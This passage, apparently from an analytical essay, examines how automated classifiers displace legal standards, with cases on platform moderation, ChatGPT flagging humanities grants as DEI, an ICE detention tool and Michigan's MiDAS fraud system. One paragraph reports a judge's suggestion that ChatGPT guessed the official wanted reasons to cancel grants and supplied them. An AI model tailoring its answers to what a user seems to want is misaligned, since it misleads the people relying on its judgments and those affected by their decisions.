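2. The team finds the cause, such as an entry in an image bank, one leaf of a logic tree, or a threshold.
3. The team finds other removals with the same cause and restores them or sends them to a reviewer.
4. The case joins the fixed test set, so that the next version of the software can't repeat the mistake unnoticed.

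The third step is easiest with matching software, which can list every post it matched to an entry. It is also fairly easy with a logic tree, because the team can search for every post whose outcome depended on the faulty leaf. With a trained model, there is no single cause to search for. The team can look for similar wording, but a reviewer should read the results in context before restoring anything.

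Griffin and Stallman would put most of the effort into having policy experts examine representative samples of decisions and correct the system. They would give thorough individual review mainly to people who lose an account. They consider it impractical for a human to check every complaint, and say that overworked moderators tend to approve whatever the software decided.

The first objection seems weaker than the second. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 165 million complaints, that would take 5.5 million hours, or about 1,600 full-time employees over two years across all platforms. Facebook had 15,000 moderators when Griffin and Stallman wrote. Companies have cut those jobs since, and a better appeal form would bring in more complaints, but the number of staff needed isn't absurd. A better reason for doubt is that a tired moderator may not correct many mistakes at two minutes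 per complaint. Reviewing samples also doesn't help someone whose wrongly removed post isn't in them, so a platform needs both samples and individual appeals.

Complaints by organisations can supply evidence that single appeals don't. The Slovak group digiQ took posts attacking Roma, migrants and other minorities to Appeals Centre Europe, which found that 84% of those it reviewed broke the platforms' rules. Most were in Slovak, and had either got past the platforms' filters or not been assessed. This suggests that moderation is weak in Slovak, which a platform could check by sampling posts in that language. The centre passed summaries of these cases to the European Commission for its report on systemic risks.

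Organisations can also complain to a regulator about the complaint system itself. HateAid did so seven times, mostly to the German regulator, and in several cases waited six or seven months to learn that its complaint had gone to Ireland, where many platforms have their European headquarters. One complaint against Meta became part of proceedings by the European Commission. The Commission has since issued preliminary findings on platforms' reporting and appeal systems (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026). The Commission can fine the platforms if it confirms these findings, whereas a settlement body can only ask a platform to reverse its decision.

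## When the classifier becomes the working legal standard

The working legal standard is the test that decides cases in practice, even if it differs from the one in the statute. A classifier can become that standard without anyone intending to change the law. A complaint can show that one decision was wrong, but it seldom shows that the pipeline applies a different test from the statute's.

### From proxy to standard

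Software can't directly measure whether a post meets section 130, so the team behind the invented platform picks a proxy, such as resemblance to posts that people have labelled as hate speech. Moderators see the classifier's score beside each comment. Most flagged comments are illegal, so agreeing with the score is usually right, and after a few thousand comments it is also the quickest option. Few authors appeal. Users work out what gets removed and write "unalive" for "kill", much as YouTube creators trim music to get past Content ID. Some people also leave out lawful remarks that might be removed.

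The last step is retraining. In the first section's example, the classifier flagged 800 of 1,000 illegal posts and 180 lawful ones. Suppose the platform removes everything flagged, restores nine lawful posts after appeals, and trains the next version on the results. The new labels mark 971 posts as illegal, although 171 of them are lawful, and mark the 200 missed illegal posts as lawful. A model that copied these labels perfectly would score 100% for precision and recall in the platform's test. Measured against the law, its precision would be 82% and its recall 80%, but the platform's test could no longer detect these errors.

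### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The best-documented example comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds books, archives, museums and research. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. The federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits reconstructed how officials had chosen these grants (McMahon, 2026, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*).

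The 1965 statute that created the agency contains little about taking grants back. If a recipient substantially fails to satisfy a grant's purposes, the chairperson may hold the failure against future applications, stop the recipient from using the agency's name, or require a disclaimer. An official with about two decades at the agency could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken the grant terms.

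In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to terminate grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), to the extent the law allowed. The order didn't define DEI. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A". On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or the humanities before joining the administration.

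Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated N/A. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) counts 1,162 descriptions, each submitted with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then explaining why without using the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Fox testified that he hadn't defined DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He gave it only the short description of each project, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

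| Project | Answer | Reason ChatGPT gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | Yes | It celebrates the period's architecture and culture |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Yes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
| A scholarly edition of laws inscribed in classical Rome | Yes | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
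| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A documentary on the 1873 Colfax Massacre of Black Americans | Yes | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | Yes | They recognise the veterans' contributions |
| Discussions of war literature with veterans and others in West Texas | No | It "focuses on veterans" |

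The plastics and West Texas answers even contain the phrases that the prompt had forbidden. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have guessed that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but the prompt's wording is a simpler explanation. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture, identity or access, so the question sets a very low threshold. The agency's staff had asked the narrower question of whether a grant promoted DEI.

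Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and produced a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. The totals in the case suggest that ChatGPT said yes to about 700 of its 1,162 descriptions, or roughly 60%. (This assumes that the rest of the approximately 1,517 grants under review were ones that staff had flagged.)

The reviewers didn't correct these answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. On 1 April Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, recommended keeping any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and when lawyers later showed him some of them, he agreed that they made no sense.

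The letters to recipients mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. They used the same boilerplate about the agency's priorities, the president's agenda and a failure to comply with the grant's terms. DOGE staff sent them from an outside email address and typed McDonald's signature. The first 27 documents the government produced in court contained nothing about ChatGPT, and its use became known only after the judge ordered the government to produce more.

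### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that a new administration may set its own priorities and needn't subsidise every kind of speech. It also argued that any classification by viewpoint had been made by ChatGPT, not the government. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

On 7 May 2026 McMahon rejected this defence, writing that there was "no distinction to be drawn" between the government and ChatGPT. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. McMahon compared the defence to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented case citations. The terminations were unlawful because they discriminated by viewpoint and perceived political association, because they classified projects by race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics, and because Congress had given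 DOGE no power over the grants.

The ruling doesn't forbid agencies to use language models, and a more accurate model wouldn't have made the terminations lawful. If ChatGPT had not flagged the Roman laws or the Dutch house, and had flagged only projects that everybody would call DEI, the government would still have been cancelling grants because of their viewpoint. When the government argued that the court would have to examine whether each grant really was DEI, McMahon responded that it didn't matter whether the label was correct, because any grant that received it was marked for cancellation.

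But ChatGPT probably affected the outcome less than the prompt suggests. The government cancelled 1,477 grants and kept about 40. It cancelled all 1,057 grants labelled DEI, and also about 420 of the roughly 460 without the label, because officials wanted a clean slate after the Biden years. ChatGPT supplied the working standard for the grants it flagged, but the officials were already looking for grants to cancel.

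McMahon ordered the government to rescind the notices but did not require it to pay out money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, but according to the American Council of Learned Societies (2026), it must comply with the ruling during the appeal. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that the agency has begun restoring the grants.

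### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone whom the law doesn't require it to detain, an officer decides whether to release them until their hearing. The test is whether the person would endanger others or miss the hearing. From 2013, a software tool called the Risk Classification Assessment scored both risks and recommended detention or release. Officers could override the recommendation.

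Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the tool the year before so that it no longer recommended release, even for people it rated low risk for both danger and flight. The software still rated people as low, medium or high risk. The statute and the regulations on danger and flight hadn't changed.

According to figures obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued over the practice, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated low risk until June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. In March 2020, in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a federal judge ordered the office to go back to deciding each case individually.

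We can't attribute the whole fall to the software. The new administration had announced that it would stop releasing people after arrest, so officers might have detained nearly everyone even without the tool. The change brought the tool into line with the policy. An officer who wanted to release a low-risk person now had to go against the recommendation as well as the prevailing attitude in the agency.

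### Fraud findings without a person

Michigan's unemployment agency gave up human judgment more completely. In October 2013, it began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud by intentionally making a false statement or hiding a material fact. MiDAS used a mismatch between the claimant's records and the employer's as a proxy for fraud.

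Some mismatches arose because the system spread earnings evenly over time. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the remaining weeks. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, the earnings are about $460 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden income in every week of the claim.

MiDAS then sent a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account the claimant had stopped using after finding work. If no answer came within ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud without requiring an employee to review the case. The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, so $3,000 in benefits became a debt of $15,000 before interest.

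Michigan later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and concluded that about 93% were wrong. That error rate is far higher than a strict threshold would produce. MiDAS wasn't measuring intent, and a person's failure to answer a question they never saw is not evidence of intent. A large share of the findings that involved employees were also wrong. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

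### House rules in place of illegality

Platforms have replaced a legal category more quietly and on a far larger scale, as the statements of reasons required by the DSA show. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements sent to the EU's database in November 2023 and found that nearly all cited the platform's own terms, not the law. The share was still 99% in the first half of 2025. Platforms also put many decisions under a catch-all heading, "scope of platform service", which covers things such as nudity, the wrong language and goods the site doesn't allow.

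One explanation is that platforms check reported posts against their own rules before they check them against the law. Another is that their own rules are easier to apply in every country at once.

The reporting categories may be one cause. A platform that files a decision under illegality has to name the law and explain why the post breaks it, while one that files it under its own terms only has to cite a clause. The list of topics also has a single heading for "illegal or harmful speech", so a crime and a lawful but nasty remark can end up in the same row. If the form is part of the problem, the 99% overstates how far platforms have abandoned the law, because some of those posts were also illegal but weren't recorded that way. Snapchat's reports support this, since they often recorded both grounds. The form can't be the only cause, though, because it allows other platforms to record both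 too.

As a result, a user who has lost a hundred posts under the house rules may have no post on record as "manifestly illegal", so the platform suspends the account, if at all, under its own strike system. Article 23's duty to suspend repeat offenders remains in force but rarely determines whether an account is suspended.

### Citron, Burk and Strandburg

The best-known account of how software displaces law is *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron. American agencies normally have to publish a draft and take comments before making a binding rule. Citron argued that programmers often change policy by accident when they translate it into code, in effect making a new rule that nobody published. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical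 cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in any law. She recommended keeping an audit trail of the rules applied in each case, testing the code against the policy, and not automating decisions that depend on a standard.

MiDAS fits this account almost perfectly, because somebody wrote code that treated silence as intent. The detention tool fits less well, because officials changed its output on purpose, not through an error in translating the law into code, and the software made the change hard to see. In the humanities case, an official made the rule without a programmer, by typing one sentence.

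In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), Katherine Strandburg looks at how decision criteria are developed, before they are applied to any individual case. In a large organisation, different people set the goals, develop the criteria and apply them, and they have to explain themselves to one another. An inscrutable tool interrupts those explanations. Experts can't tell which features it uses, so they can't judge whether its criteria will work in unusual cases. But Strandburg argues that an organisation can explain a good deal without explaining the model's inner workings, such as what outcome it chose to predict, what data it used and how it tested the result.

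The humanities case supports her more strongly than any other here. The president's order left DEI undefined, Fox passed the word on without defining it, and McDonald received rationales without knowing where they came from. Nobody in that chain could have said what the criterion was. But MiDAS shows that a system can fail without being inscrutable, since its rule was easy to explain and still wrong about 93% of the time.

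Dan Burk is the most pessimistic of the three. In *Algorithmic Legal Metrics* (2021), he draws on sociological research into rankings and scores, which finds that people change their behavior when they are measured. A metric that assigns legal status therefore changes the conduct it was meant to assess. Burk doubts the usual remedies for this reason. Publishing a score, for example, may make things worse, because more people will aim at the score instead of the legal duty behind it.

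The evidence for Burk's effect is thinner. It describes evasive spellings and trimmed music clips well, but it explains little about Michigan or the detention centres, where people didn't know what the software was counting and had no chance to adapt. The terminated humanities grants were older than the prompt, so applicants couldn't have worded their proposals to avoid it either. The effect should appear later, if researchers start to leave words such as "inclusive" out of their applications. It probably depends on how long a classifier has been in use and how much people know about it.

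Citron would publish more, while Burk warns that people may adapt to published rules in harmful ways. Citron's argument is stronger for the cases here. Publishing the Michigan rule would have exposed within weeks that it didn't test for intent, and it is hard to see what harmful adaptation would have followed. Burk's warning applies better to spam, fraud rings and hate speech, where some users want to know exactly how far they can go.

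### Officials take shortcuts too

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that officials also use proxies and rarely write them down. The two Miami immigration judges who treated Colombian asylum seekers so differently each had a private working standard. In the humanities case, Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" before the first meeting at the agency, and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he admitted were subjective. Without ChatGPT, he and Cavanaugh might well have reached similar results by reading the spreadsheet themselves.

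Software also leaves better evidence than an official's private rule of thumb. McMahon could quote the exact question asked about every grant and the exact answer. But the plaintiffs obtained those records only by suing, and a person who receives a boilerplate letter can't quote a prompt they don't know about.

A published rule can be fairer than case-by-case judgment, even if it replaces some of that judgment. In 1978 the US Social Security Administration published a grid that uses a claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity to determine whether there are enough jobs they could do. Until then, it had relied on experts who could reach different conclusions about similar people. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The agency had the authority to make the rule, it adopted the grid through public rulemaking, and claimants could still show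 that the grid didn't fit them. Germany's 15-second limit for film clips has the same features. The recall targets that American judges have accepted for document searches share them to a lesser degree, since both sides know that the search will miss some documents.

A classifier can therefore legitimately become the working standard if somebody with authority adopts it openly and people can argue that their case is different. The humanities prompt met none of these conditions. A platform's house rules do better because they are public and open to complaint, but the platform makes them, not the legislature. The argument for consistency also has a limit, because a consistent system repeats its mistakes. MiDAS made the same mistake thousands of times, while a careless official would have harmed only the people in one queue.

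### What an auditor can check

An auditor can begin by comparing how often reviewers overrule the software with how often it is wrong. Suppose moderators confirmed 198 of 200 flagged comments, and lawyers who review the same comments without seeing the scores find 40 of them lawful. The moderators corrected at most two of the 40 mistakes, so the score effectively determined the outcomes. If the lawyers find only three lawful comments, the 198 confirmations look reasonable. The same check would help a court apply the SCHUFA ruling.

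The direction of the departures matters too. If officers in an immigration office often override "release" but never "detain", the office applies a stricter standard than its tool. The auditor should also ask what happens to people who disagree. McDonald's objections changed nothing, so his presence in the process did not act as a safeguard.

The next check is whether outcomes change when the classifier changes but the law doesn't. The auditor compares the dates of changes to the threshold, prompt or model with the dates of new statutes and rulings. A jump in outcomes that coincides only with a change to the classifier needs an explanation. The fall in New York releases from 47% to 3% is the kind of jump to look for, though the auditor would have to separate the effect of the software from that of a new policy.

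Rerunning old cases avoids that problem. A tester could rerun the 1,162 grant descriptions after replacing "relate at all to DEI" with "have the main purpose of promoting DEI" and adding a definition. If the answer for a grant changes, its label depended on the wording of the question and not on any law. American Historical Association (2026) lists the spreadsheet of prompts and answers among the discovery documents on its website, so outsiders could try this.

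Changing a classifier's threshold will always change the outcome of some cases, because any cut-off has borderline cases on either side. If a platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 and removes another 400 posts a week, that alone doesn't show that the threshold has become the legal standard. The auditor also needs to know whether a person reviews those 400 posts before they are removed, and what share of them a lawyer would call illegal. The threshold has become the standard if it determines the final outcome for those posts and nobody can link the number to the statute.

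Finally, the auditor can read the reasons given for a sample of decisions and check whether each one includes a legal element and a fact that satisfies it, as in "calls for violence, because 'smoked them out' refers to the hostel". A reason fails if it gives only a house rule, a catch-all heading or a score, or if it would fit any other case just as well. The humanities letters fail because more than 1,400 people received substantially the same one.

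Good written reasons are weaker evidence of how a case was decided than they used to be, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph about section 130 after the score has settled the outcome. To test whether this happened, the auditor can remove the score and the verdict from the file, give the stated facts to a lawyer who hasn't seen the case, and ask for a decision. If lawyers often decide differently, the written reasons didn't produce the outcomes.
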